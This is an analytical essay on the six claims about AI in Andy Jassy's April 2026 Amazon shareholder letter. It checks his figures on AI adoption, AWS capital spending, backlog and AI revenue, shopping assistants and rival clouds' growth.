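# Andy Jassy's "six truths" about AI in Amazon's April 2026 shareholder letter

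## The letter, the six claims and the terms they use

On 9 April 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, published his annual letter to its shareholders. Amazon was planning to spend about $200 billion that year on data centres, chips, warehouses and other long-lived assets, much of it for artificial intelligence. In the middle of the letter, Jassy argued that this spending would earn a good return. He made the argument in six numbered points, which he introduced as "some truths that are hard to debate."

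Jassy joined Amazon in May 1997, three days after his last graduate-school exam, as he recalls in the full text of the letter on Amazon's site. He ran Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, from April 2006 until July 2021, when he took over Amazon from its founder, Jeff Bezos. Those dates come from Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Most of the spending he defends goes to AWS, which he led for fifteen years.

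AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers over the internet. Start-ups, banks and government agencies can use its servers instead of buying and maintaining their own, along with storage, databases and hundreds of other services, and they mostly pay for what they use. For AI, a customer might rent chips to train a model, or pay for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. In 2025 AWS brought in $128.7 billion, 18% of Amazon's sales, but its operating income (revenue less the costs of running the business, before interest and tax) was $45.6 billion, 57% of the company's total.

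The letter is Jassy's fifth in a series that Bezos began in 1997 and that Amazon archives online. It opens Amazon's printed *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) referred shareholders to that report before they voted at the annual meeting on 20 May. Shareholders see little of the company's planning, and in the letter the chief executive tells them what he is betting on and why.

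Amazon reprints the 1997 letter at the end of each new one, and two of Bezos's promises in it are directly relevant to 2026. He promised to explain the company's bold choices so that shareholders could "evaluate for yourselves" whether the investments were rational. He also wrote that if Amazon had to choose between making its accounts look good and maximizing the present value of its future cash flows, it would choose the cash flows. It is fair to hold Jassy to that standard because his plan gives up cash today for a larger amount he expects later.

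A shareholder letter is also advocacy, and the chief executive chooses which figures to include. One of the most important figures in this letter is AWS's revenue from AI. Amazon had not reported that kind of number before, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Jassy did not define what counts as AI revenue.

### Why the spending needed a defence

Jassy had announced the $200 billion two months earlier, on 5 February, when Amazon (2026) published its fourth-quarter results for 2025. The figure is for capital expenditure, or capex, which is cash a company spends on things it will use for years, such as land, buildings, power equipment, servers and chips. Amazon's capex was $77.7 billion in 2024 and $128.3 billion in 2025, after subtracting what it got back from equipment sales and incentives. The plan for 2026 was therefore more than 50% above 2025, which was itself 65% above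 2024. Wall Street had expected about $160 billion for 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*.

Not all of the $200 billion is for AI, or even for AWS. In his February statement, Jassy described spending "across Amazon" and listed robots and low-orbit satellites alongside AI and chips. He told analysts that day that the money would be "predominantly in AWS", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. His letter gives no dollar figure for AWS's share. That omission matters because his claim that customers have already committed to much of the spending refers only to AWS's capex, not the full $200 billion.

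People worried about the effect on free cash flow, which is the cash that a company's operations bring in minus its capex. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, when operations brought in $139.5 billion and capex was $128.3 billion. Cash from operations had risen by $23.6 billion, but capex had risen by $50.7 billion.

If Amazon's cash from operations grew by another 20% in 2026, to about $167 billion, capex of $200 billion would exceed it by about $33 billion. Free cash flow had already fallen to $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026, as Amazon reported after the letter came out. Amazon could cover the shortfall, because it ended 2025 with $123.0 billion in cash and marketable securities.

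Amazon's operating income rose 17% in 2025, to $80.0 billion, while its free cash flow fell 71%. Sceptics can correctly cite the cash figure and optimists the profit figure, because the two measures count capital spending at different times. Free cash flow counts it when Amazon pays, whereas operating income counts it through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, the years in which a company expects to use it. If AWS pays $50,000 for a server it expects to use for five years, free cash flow falls by $50,000 at the time of payment, and operating income falls by $10,000 a year for five years. Amazon's depreciation and amortisation on property and equipment came to $41.9 billion in 2025, and part of that was for assets from earlier years, so most of the year's $128.3 billion in capital spending had not yet reduced profit.

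GeekWire reported at the time that the February plan had rattled investors. Jassy told the analysts that he expected strong returns on the capital and that the plan was no "quixotic top-line grab", meaning that Amazon was not chasing sales for their own sake. He makes the same case at greater length in the April letter. The letter covers other subjects, including drones, groceries, rural delivery and a New Zealand indie band, but it focuses on AWS. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, counted 46 appearances of "AWS" in roughly ten pages, and one sentence about Amazon's advertising business.

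### What Jassy wrote

Jassy discusses AI in a part of the letter about betting big on what he calls disproportionate inflections, by which he means rare shifts that change a whole business. He concedes that such bets produce spikes in investment that "will invite scrutiny". He says AI is one of these shifts, and predicts that every "customer experience will be reinvented by AI" and that AI will also make possible "a slew of new experiences".

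Next he turns to the public debate and picks out three questions from it. Is the technology over-hyped? Are we in "a bubble"? Will the margins and the return on invested capital be appealing? His "strong conviction, at least for Amazon," was that the answers come out as "no, no, and yes." The sentence about truths that are hard to debate follows, and after it the list. In plain words, the six claims are these:

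1. People and companies have taken up AI faster than any technology before it.
2. Amazon is in the thick of the rush, and companies are choosing AWS for their AI.
3. AWS could be growing even faster than it is, because demand exceeds the capacity it has.
4. Amazon's business in its own chips is large, is growing fast and changes the economics of AWS.
5. The faster AWS grows, the more cash it has to lay out before customers start paying for the new capacity.
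6. Commitments from customers make the spending predictable.

Many readers saw the list as an excerpt on Amazon's news site, under a new introduction that promised key truths about the technology and ended "Here are six of them". Jassy's own numbering starts with adoption, after the prediction about customer experiences and the three answers, which introduce the list. In the excerpt, the prediction looks like the first truth because it comes directly after "Here are six of them". Jassy wrote "some truths", not "six truths", and the count comes from the excerpt's introduction. TechRadar's *'AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity'* used the "six truths" label in its headline and put both the prediction and "no, no, and yes" under its heading for the first truth.

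Distinguishing Jassy's evidence from his forecast and conclusions changes what he claims to have shown. The six numbered points are his evidence, and most include figures that readers can check. His statement that AI will reinvent every customer experience is a forecast with no date or measure. The three answers are his conclusions. Calling all of these "truths" means accepting his conclusions before looking at the evidence.

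Only the claim about adoption concerns AI in general. The other five are about AWS's customers, capacity, chips, cash and contracts. That focus fits Jassy's qualifier "at least for Amazon". A bubble is normally a condition of a whole market, in which prices or investment have run far ahead of anything the assets can earn, so it is a little odd to deny one for a single company. The qualifier most naturally means that Jassy expects Amazon's spending to earn a return, whatever happens to everyone else's. Five claims about AWS could support that and still leave open whether there is a wider bubble.

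Taken in order, the six claims make one argument. Demand for AI is growing at record speed, and a good share of it comes to AWS, which cannot yet serve it all. Amazon's own chips will let AWS serve it more cheaply. Cash flow looks poor for now because Amazon has to spend before the revenue arrives, and signed contracts lower the risk that it never does. Even if AI spreads faster than any earlier technology, AWS could earn a bad return on it by paying too much for equipment or having to cut its prices. For an investor, the return therefore depends far more on the chips, the timing of the cash and the contracts than on how fast AI is adopted.

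The six claims also differ in how "hard to debate" they are. Amazon, at least, has a record of how much power capacity AWS added in 2025. Jassy's claim that the chips business "will be much larger than most think" is a forecast, as is his expectation that this wave of investment will turn out as well as the first one, which built AWS.

### Reading the numbers

Jassy gives several figures as a revenue run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. AWS sold $35.6 billion of services in the fourth quarter of 2025, and four times that is $142 billion, the run rate in the letter. Its actual revenue for 2025 was $128.7 billion, because the earlier quarters were smaller. When a business is growing steadily, its run rate is above the past year's revenue and below the next year's, and there is nothing wrong with using it. A run rate can mislead when it is based on one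 unusually good quarter or month, or when it is compared with another company's annual sales.

Backlog is revenue that customers have committed to but AWS has not yet earned. Company accounts call it remaining performance obligations. If a customer agrees to spend $10 billion over five years and uses $2 billion of services in the first, the backlog from that contract is $8 billion. In February, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*, Jassy put the total for AWS at $244 billion, nearly twice its 2025 revenue. The *Form 10-K* gives the same figure, which covers only contracts with original terms of more than a year. Their average remaining life is 4.1 years, and the timing of the revenue depends on how much customers use and on whether Amazon delivers. Backlog is revenue, not profit, and AWS still has to build and power the machines before it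 can earn any of it.

Jassy's third question pairs two measures that are easy to confuse. One is operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue. Amazon's operating income of $80.0 billion on sales of $716.9 billion gives a margin of 11.2%, and AWS's $45.6 billion on $128.7 billion gives 35.4%. People in finance measure changes in margin in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise in AWS's margin from 35.4% to 38.4% would be 300 basis points. Jassy uses this unit when he estimates what Amazon's chips will save.

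Return on invested capital, or ROIC, is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital used to earn it. A data centre that costs $1 billion to build and equip, and then earns $120 million a year after tax, has a ROIC of 12%. If it had cost $2 billion and earned the same profit on the same sales, its operating margin would be the same but its ROIC would be 6%. A healthy margin at AWS therefore cannot settle the argument about returns, because when a company adds capital as fast as Amazon is, its margin can hold up for years while the return on each new dollar invested falls.

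Jassy is least specific about returns, the measure that matters most for a $200 billion outlay. He describes the cumulative free cash flow and ROIC on AWS's investments as "quite attractive" a couple of years after the assets go into service, but gives no percentage for the first wave of AWS spending or for this one.

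## How fast AI is being adopted and what it changes for customers

Jassy's first claim is that "we have never seen a technology more quickly adopted than AI", and most of his evidence concerns one product. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. By his count that was four times faster than TikTok and 15 times faster than Instagram, and ChatGPT now has over 900 million weekly users. He adds that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each reportedly have a revenue run rate approaching $30 billion. His claim is slightly stronger than the one in his previous letter, a year earlier, where he wrote that AI was moving faster than "almost anything technology has ever seen".

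### Where the 100 million came from

The famous figure of 100 million monthly active ChatGPT users in January 2023 began as an outside estimate. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published it on 1 February 2023, using data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates how many people visit websites. Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. ChatGPT averaged about 13 million different visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. UBS put December's monthly users at about 57 million, according to Gizmodo, so the audience would have nearly doubled in a month.

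For the other two apps, Hu cited figures from a different analytics firm, Sensor Tower. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch, and Instagram took two and a half years. Dividing those times by two months gives multiples of 4.5 and 15, so Jassy's arithmetic is correct, though it slightly understates the multiple for TikTok.

The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months is less secure. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) cited a press report in which two people who had seen the figures gave a much lower count of more than 30 million users two months after launch, and roughly five million visits a day. Willison thought this much more reliable than Similarweb's data, which come partly from browser extensions. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because 13 million daily visitors must make at least 13 million daily visits, well over twice what the insiders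 reported. If the insiders were right, ChatGPT reached 100 million users some time after January 2023, and both of Jassy's multiples are too high. Jassy presents the two-month figure as fact, as does nearly everyone else, including OpenAI, which called itself the "fastest to 100 million users" in a March 2026 statement that appears in Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026).

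Threads is a bigger problem for the word "never". Meta launched the social network on 5 July 2023, and five days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 100 million sign-ups. CBS News' *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says Threads has passed 100 million signups* reported that Threads had broken ChatGPT's record for reaching that number fastest. But daily users fell from a peak of 44 million to below 8 million by the end of July, a drop of 82%, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Morris (2023) in *Threads traffic continues to spiral, now down 82%*.

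Jassy's claim of "never" was false when he wrote it if adoption means signing up, but ChatGPT is easily ahead if it means continuing to use a product. The episode is also a good reason to give little weight to any product's first two months, including ChatGPT's.

Jassy's comparison also mixes categories. His claim is about a technology, but TikTok, Instagram, Threads and ChatGPT are applications that run on phones and computers people already owned. A free app can gain users in weeks because other companies have already laid the cables and sold the phones. It would be fairer to compare AI as a technology with the personal computer or the mobile phone, but Jassy mentions neither. His only comparison of that kind is with electricity.

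### Using it and paying for it

The 900 million weekly users are better evidence than the 100 million, because they show habitual use. They amount to about one person in nine worldwide. But investors can't infer much about what people would pay from weekly use of a product with a free version. OpenAI said in March that it was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. That comes to about $27 a year for each weekly user, and some of it came from businesses buying access to the models.

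Anthropic is an even clearer example of the gap between user numbers and revenue. In the week of Jassy's letter, Anthropic (2026) announced that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) put OpenAI at about $25 billion and noted that Anthropic had overtaken it with far fewer users. Jassy's "approaching $30 billion" was therefore slightly low for Anthropic and slightly high for OpenAI. Axios also looked for a company in any industry or era that had grown its own sales this quickly at this size, and found none.

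OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so much since April that Jassy's figures now look small. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's annual revenue run rate above $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, reports that its run rate was $81 billion by November and that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

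The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because they record revenue differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform such as AWS, You and Bye explain, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, so Jassy has an interest in its success. Neither point changes the overall picture much, since the companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Revenue supports Jassy's first claim much better than the user count he leads with. It is also closer to what AWS needs, because AWS earns nothing from a chatbot's popularity unless somebody pays for the computing.

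It is less clear how widely the spending has spread. You and Bye suggest that one explanation for this year's acceleration is coding agents, AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. If they are right, much of the new spending comes from one kind of work. They leave open whether other kinds will follow or whether growth will slow, as it did in 2024 after the first rush to ChatGPT.

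### Ten times faster than electricity

Jassy compares the spread of AI to that of electricity. He writes that when Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, most people saw a better way to light a room and not something that would eventually reorganise every factory and home. Electricity "took 40 years to get where it was going", he writes, and AI "appears to be moving ten times faster."

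At ten times the speed, a forty-year transition would take four years. If AI's transition began with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, it should have finished by November 2026. That date has just passed, so the claim can now be checked.

Jassy may not have intended this calculation. He wrote that AI "may" have an impact comparable to electricity's and only "appears" to be moving faster. His forecast a year earlier was also slower. He said the changes would not all come in a year or two, but would not take ten. Counted from April 2025, that means between 2027 and 2035, or about three to nine times the speed of electricity. Still, he gave a number in a letter defending $200 billion of spending, and it is useful because economic historians know quite well what electricity had achieved after forty years and why it took so long.

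The standard account is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economist Paul David tried to explain why computers had spread through American business without any visible jump in productivity. He found a precedent in the dynamo. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison's station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity took off.

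The delay had to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so all the machines stopped if the shaft did. Long shafts wasted power, so owners put up compact buildings of several storeys and placed each machine where the shaft could reach it, whether or not that suited the work.

When factory owners first bought electric motors, many of them replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work needed and shut down one section without stopping the rest. But these gains required a new factory, and an owner whose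 old one still ran well had little reason to scrap it. Engineers and managers were also slow to learn how to design the new kind of plant.

Businesses can get AI much more easily than they could get electric power in 1890, because it arrives over connections they already have. But David's history suggests that reorganising work around it will be slow, and the figures for 2026 are roughly what one would expect if so.

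A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These figures are shares of firms, so a business where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service with AI.

In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees surveyed in the third quarter said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. Most employees who use AI at work therefore don't use it daily.

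In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit. That share had not risen, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales were multiplying. One possible explanation is that many companies have added AI without reorganizing their work around it. Another is that the gains are real but go elsewhere, such as to employees who finish early or customers who pay lower prices. The survey figure can't show which explanation is right.

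AI is spreading faster than electricity did. A quarter of firms used AI after four years, while electricity supplied only 5% of factory power after seventeen. These percentages measure different things, but the gap is large. By 1922, though, electricity supplied half of American factory power and had changed how factories were laid out. AI had not changed most workplaces to that extent by the end of 2026, so "ten times faster" describes its adoption better than its effects.

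### From "virtually every" to "every"

Jassy introduces his list with the prediction that "Every customer experience will be reinvented by AI". In the 2025 letter, he wrote that generative AI would reinvent "virtually every customer experience we know". The omission of "virtually" may mean little, because he also wrote "every" without it in the 2025 letter, when explaining why Amazon was investing so heavily. Fox Business' *Amazon disrupting itself, rebuilding customer shopping experience around AI from ground up* quotes him as writing that AI will "reshape every customer experience we offer", which is a narrower prediction because it covers only Amazon's own products and uses a milder verb than "reinvent".

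The difference between "every" and "virtually every" matters if the sentence is supposed to be a truth. Taken literally, "every" would be refuted by a single experience that stays much the same, such as a haircut, whereas "virtually every" allowed for exceptions. But "reinvented" has no threshold, so someone defending the claim could count a haircut booked through a chatbot. Jassy himself makes an exception of sorts for retail. According to HomePage News' *CEO Jassy Emphasizes Amazon Retail Advantages in Shareholder Letter* (2026), he argued that customers will always care about selection, low prices and fast delivery, and that AI shopping will spread most widely once people feel comfortable with it. AI can change how someone finds a kettle, but fast delivery still depends on having one in a nearby warehouse.

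Amazon's shops are the best place to test the prediction, because Jassy controls them and has a strong incentive to show results. According to the 2025 letter, Amazon was building more than 1,000 generative AI applications, but that number measures effort rather than results. Most of the results Amazon has published concern its shopping assistant, a chatbot in its store that answers questions about products, tracks prices and can buy an item when it reaches a price the customer has set. The assistant was called Rufus until May 2026, when Amazon replaced it with Alexa for Shopping. The figures in the table come from Fortune (2025), Modern Retail (2026), Retail Dive (2026) and Herrera (2026), *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*.

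| When Amazon gave the figures | People who had used the assistant | What Amazon said about their buying |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Rufus) | 250 million so far that year | 60% more likely to complete a purchase; over $10 billion a year in extra sales expected |
| February 2026 (Rufus) | 300 million in 2025 | Nearly $12 billion a year in extra sales |
| Summer 2026 (Alexa for Shopping) | Over 350 million in 12 months | US users spend 40% more per order |
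| October 2026 (Alexa for Shopping) | Over 400 million in 12 months | US users spend 50% more per order |

Use of the assistant is clearly growing, with interactions up 570% in the year to October 2026. But the user counts have the same weakness as the Threads sign-ups, since they include anyone who tried the assistant once in a year. Amazon also places the assistant where shoppers will come across it. Since November 2025 it has sold advertisers "sponsored prompts", which Modern Retail describes as suggested questions that appear in search results and on product pages. Jassy told analysts in April that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with one of these prompts continue the conversation about the brand (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

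Alexa+ is the newer AI version of Amazon's voice assistant. Jassy said on the same call that its customers talk to it twice as much as to the old Alexa, complete three times as many purchases on their devices and stream 25% more music. By the summer, according to Retail Dive, Amazon was also saying that people who try Alexa+ join Prime, its membership programme, at nearly 25% higher rates.

### Why bigger orders do not prove that the assistant works

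Users of the assistant spend 50% more per order, but this does not show that the assistant makes them spend more. Customers choose when to use it, and they are more likely to want help with a laptop than with toilet paper.

Suppose a shop takes 1,000 orders for electronics, averaging $190, and 1,000 orders for household basics, averaging $30. The shop has an assistant that has no effect on what anyone buys. Customers consult it for 30% of the electronics orders and 10% of the basics. The 400 orders with the assistant, 300 of them for electronics, average $150, while the other 1,600 average $100. Customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order only because they consult it more often when buying electronics.

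The 60% figure from 2025 has the same flaw. Someone who asks whether a tent is waterproof probably already plans to buy one. Similarly, people who try Alexa+ may well be people who like Amazon's services and would have joined Prime anyway.

The $10 billion and $12 billion of "incremental" sales in the table do not resolve this objection. The word normally means sales that would not otherwise have happened, but according to ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $ 10 billion in sales* (2025), Amazon credits Rufus with any sale made within seven days of the customer starting there. This rule shows that the chat came before the purchase but cannot establish that the purchase depended on it. Even at face value, $12 billion is about 2% of what Amazon sold outside AWS in 2025, which would be a good return on a chatbot but falls short of reinventing the shop.

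Jassy compares customers who use the assistant with customers who do not. Amazon could test whether the assistant itself increases spending by showing it to a random half of its customers, hiding it from the rest, and comparing what everyone in each half spent, including people who ignored it.

Total sales offer a cruder check of whether the assistant increases spending. Amazon (2026) reported that North American sales rose 16% in the second quarter of 2026, and its later results (Amazon, 2026) showed a 6% rise in the third. Both figures are distorted because the annual Prime Day sale moved from the third quarter to the second in most large countries. Sales for the two quarters combined grew about 11%, compared with 12% in the first quarter, so growth did not visibly jump while interactions with the assistant were multiplying. A 2% effect would be hard to detect in figures this broad, which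 also include advertising and subscriptions, but if the assistant made hundreds of millions of people spend 50% more, the increase should be visible.

People keep using the assistant, and Sky Canaves, a retail analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told Modern Retail that AI was playing a growing part in how people shop on Amazon. The evidence indicates that many customers have changed how they look for products, but it doesn't establish how much more they buy.

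### Other companies' shopping agents

If AI does reinvent shopping, the change may happen outside Amazon's app. A customer could ask a general assistant to find and order a coffee machine from whichever shop has the best offer. On the April call, three weeks after the letter, Jassy said these outside agents still did this poorly. They often couldn't "get the pricing right or the product information right", and they had no access to a customer's purchase history. They sent Amazon only a small fraction of the business that search engines did. He had made a similar complaint the previous autumn, when CX Dive quoted him saying that the agents' prices and delivery estimates were often wrong.

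This fits awkwardly with the first claim. Shopping is the customer experience Jassy knows best, yet more than three years after ChatGPT's launch he told investors that general AI agents could not reliably read a price. He expected the agents to improve, and compared them with early search engines, which got better at sending people to shops.

In October, Jassy said that shopping through outside agents was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going straight to a retailer. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use to buy from Amazon. His expectation is reasonable because Amazon's assistant already has the customer's order history, address and payment details.

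He also has an interest in the outcome. About a month before that call, Amazon had blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, from its store, saying that Muse's access would violate the conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Herrera points out that an agent shopping for a customer never looks at the advertisements that earn Amazon much of its profit. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify have let Muse in. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up since early September, that over a quarter of its users shopped with it, and that their average purchase topped $200. Muse had far fewer users than Amazon's 400 million, but it was less than two months old, and people were already using it to buy fairly expensive things from Amazon's competitors.

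## AWS's AI revenue and the capacity limits on its growth

Jassy's second claim is that AWS gets much of the computing work for AI products such as shopping assistants, chatbots and coding agents. Amazon is "smack in the middle of this land rush", he writes, and companies "are choosing AWS for AI". His third claim is that AWS "could be growing even faster" but lacks the capacity. It makes sense to check these claims together because, if AWS is short of capacity, its revenue depends on how fast it builds as well as on how many customers prefer it, which makes revenue a poor guide to what customers think of AWS.

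### The 260-fold comparison

Jassy compares AWS's AI business with AWS itself at the same age. AWS had a revenue run rate of $58 million three years after its commercial launch. In the first quarter of 2026, three years into the AI wave, its AI revenue run rate was over $15 billion, about 260 times as much.

But AWS's AI services started from a much stronger position than AWS itself did. In its third year, AWS was a new business in a market that barely existed. It had to persuade companies to put their systems on an online retailer's machines while building its data centres, security, billing and sales force from almost nothing. Its AI services had all of these from the first day, along with AWS's existing customers. AWS's run rate was already about $80 billion in 2022, according to Jassy's remarks in CRN. A bank that keeps its records on AWS can try a model through Bedrock, the AWS service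 that offers AI models from several developers, without taking on a new supplier.

The starting date also favors AWS. Jassy's three years fit the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but SageMaker, the model-building service he lists first among AWS's AI offerings, went on sale in 2017. If the $15 billion includes SageMaker, part of this business is more than eight years old.

AWS's small revenue in its third year also accounts for much of the multiple's size. If AWS had earned twice as much that year, Jassy could have claimed only a 130-fold difference, although the AI business would be just as big. The $15 billion is impressive without the comparison, and it is easier to judge against the rest of AWS.

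### How much of AWS is AI

MarketBeat reported after the April earnings call that AWS's total run rate in the first quarter of 2026 was $150 billion, which means AI made up about a tenth of the business. By July, according to Amazon, AI accounted for over $25 billion of AWS's $169 billion run rate, or about 15%.

These shares are lower bounds because Jassy says "over" each time. Later on the July call he said "well over $25 billion", according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript in English and Chinese. If he was rounding down to the nearest $5 billion, the true shares could be as high as 13% in the first quarter and 18% in the second. The increase between the two quarters is even less certain. By his stated figures, AI added $10 billion to the run rate while AWS as a whole added about $18 billion, so AI supplied a little over half the growth. Under the same rounding,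 it could have supplied between about a quarter and four-fifths.

Jassy said that the AI run rate was growing by "triple-digit percentages", so it had at least doubled in the year since July 2025. If it had reached exactly $25 billion, AI had added between $12.5 billion and $25 billion. AWS's total run rate rose by $45 billion over the same year, so the non-AI services, which Amazon calls its core, must have added at least $20 billion and grown by between 16% and 29%.

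A year earlier, AWS as a whole had been growing at 18%, so its non-AI business had at least roughly kept up that pace. The $15 billion surely includes some money that customers would otherwise have spent on other AWS services, but this can't be happening on a large scale if the rest of the business is growing this fast.

Amazon has not disclosed how it defines AI revenue, and the definition could change the figure substantially. A coding agent's model writes code on an AI chip, for example, but the agent then runs and tests that code on ordinary processors and stores the results on ordinary disks. On the July call, Jassy said that most of this work by agents, and much of the later training of models, uses ordinary processors, and he treated it as part of the core. If Amazon's accountants do the same, the AI figure understates how much of AWS's revenue depends on AI. The core would then benefit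 while AI is booming but lose some of its growth if the boom ended.

When a customer pays for a model on Bedrock, Amazon could count the whole payment as revenue or only the part it keeps. The same question arises in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts.

### Jassy's four reasons

Jassy gives four reasons why customers choose AWS for AI. He says AWS has the widest range of AI services. Customers want to run models close to their data, and more of that data is in AWS than anywhere else. Using AI makes them use more of AWS's other services. Finally, he says AWS is the most secure and reliable provider.

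In October he described these as parts of a flywheel, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the earnings call. Companies move to AWS for its features and security, the data they bring attracts AI work, that work uses more ordinary computing and storage, and AWS reinvests in its basic services.

The case for offering a wide range of models assumes that no single model will dominate. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports Jassy's prediction that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads, and that most customers will use several. If he is right, a provider that offers models from many developers is in a good position.

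Amazon says that in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the number of tokens (fragments of text) processed on Bedrock rose nearly 17-fold, and the largest US companies' spending on it rose nearly sevenfold. But customers can also buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's models directly from those companies, so Bedrock's main benefit to them is convenience.

Closeness to data matters because of latency, the delay while information travels. Suppose a chatbot takes four seconds to answer a bank's customer, and the bank's records are in another company's data centre 20 milliseconds away. One lookup makes the wait half a percent longer, which nobody would notice. An agent that makes 500 lookups, one after another, adds ten seconds. Latency is therefore a weak reason to run simple chatbots near the data, but it matters more as companies move to agents.

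AWS may well hold more business data than any other cloud, but much of the world's business data is probably not in any cloud yet. Jassy said on the July call that 85% of global IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises.

The growth of AWS's core services is decent evidence that AI leads customers to buy other services too. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that customers who invest in AI also increase their spending on core services. But that could be partly because companies with rising technology budgets tend to buy more of both.

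Jassy gives no measurements of security or reliability, saying only that customers "continue to remark" on AWS's advantage. AWS had a large outage in October 2025, and Constellation Research headlined its article on AWS's explanation "When automation bites back". One outage does not show that AWS is less reliable than its rivals. Ranking them would require each provider's hours of downtime over several years, weighted by how many customers each failure affected.

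### How the rival clouds have done

If customers have good reasons to prefer AWS for AI, the preference should show when AWS is compared with its two main competitors, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. All three have reported revenue for July to September 2026. The competitors' figures in the table come from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the 2025 growth rates come from Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. The last column is calculated from the 2026 revenue and growth.

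| Cloud | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in Q3 2025 | Growth in Q3 2026 | Revenue added since Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 20% | 39% | $13.0 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 40% | 48% | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 34% | 103% | $15.6 billion |

These categories don't match exactly. Azure excludes Microsoft's office software, which is part of a wider category called Microsoft Cloud. That category grew 30% to $63.9 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, so Microsoft looks much slower or faster than AWS depending on which category is compared. Google Cloud has long included Workspace, Google's office software. Subscriptions to office software rarely double in a year, so Google's computing business has probably grown faster than 103%.

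Comparing AI revenue alone would be a more direct test, but it would require a common definition of AI revenue, and Amazon has not even published its own. Total cloud revenue has the advantage of including revenue from the ordinary computing that comes with AI use.

AWS's growth rate has nearly doubled in a year but is still lower than Azure's and Google Cloud's. Jassy's usual defence is that AWS is bigger. In July 2025, when AWS was growing at 18%, he pointed out that it already had a run rate of $123 billion (Fortune, 2025). Azure had around two-thirds of AWS's revenue at the time, and Google Cloud less than half. Herrera (2026) explains the latest figures similarly in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, saying that AWS grows more slowly than its peers because it pioneered the business.

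AWS's larger size can explain a lower percentage growth rate, because the same dollar increase is a smaller share of a larger business, but it can't explain adding fewer dollars. Size therefore explains why AWS grew more slowly than Azure, since AWS added about $2 billion more. It doesn't explain the gap with Google Cloud, which added more dollars than AWS ($15.6 billion) to a business that had been less than half the size.

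A year earlier, AWS had 47% of the three companies' combined revenue. It accounted for only a third of the revenue they added over the following year, and its share fell to 42%. Google does not seem to have grown by selling at a loss. Its cloud business had an operating margin of 36.2%, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. AWS's margin was about 39%.

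So companies are choosing AWS for AI, but its rivals received a larger share of their new spending in the past year than of their earlier spending. Even Anthropic, in which Amazon owns a stake, has split its commitments among several suppliers. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing, including at least $110 billion with Amazon.

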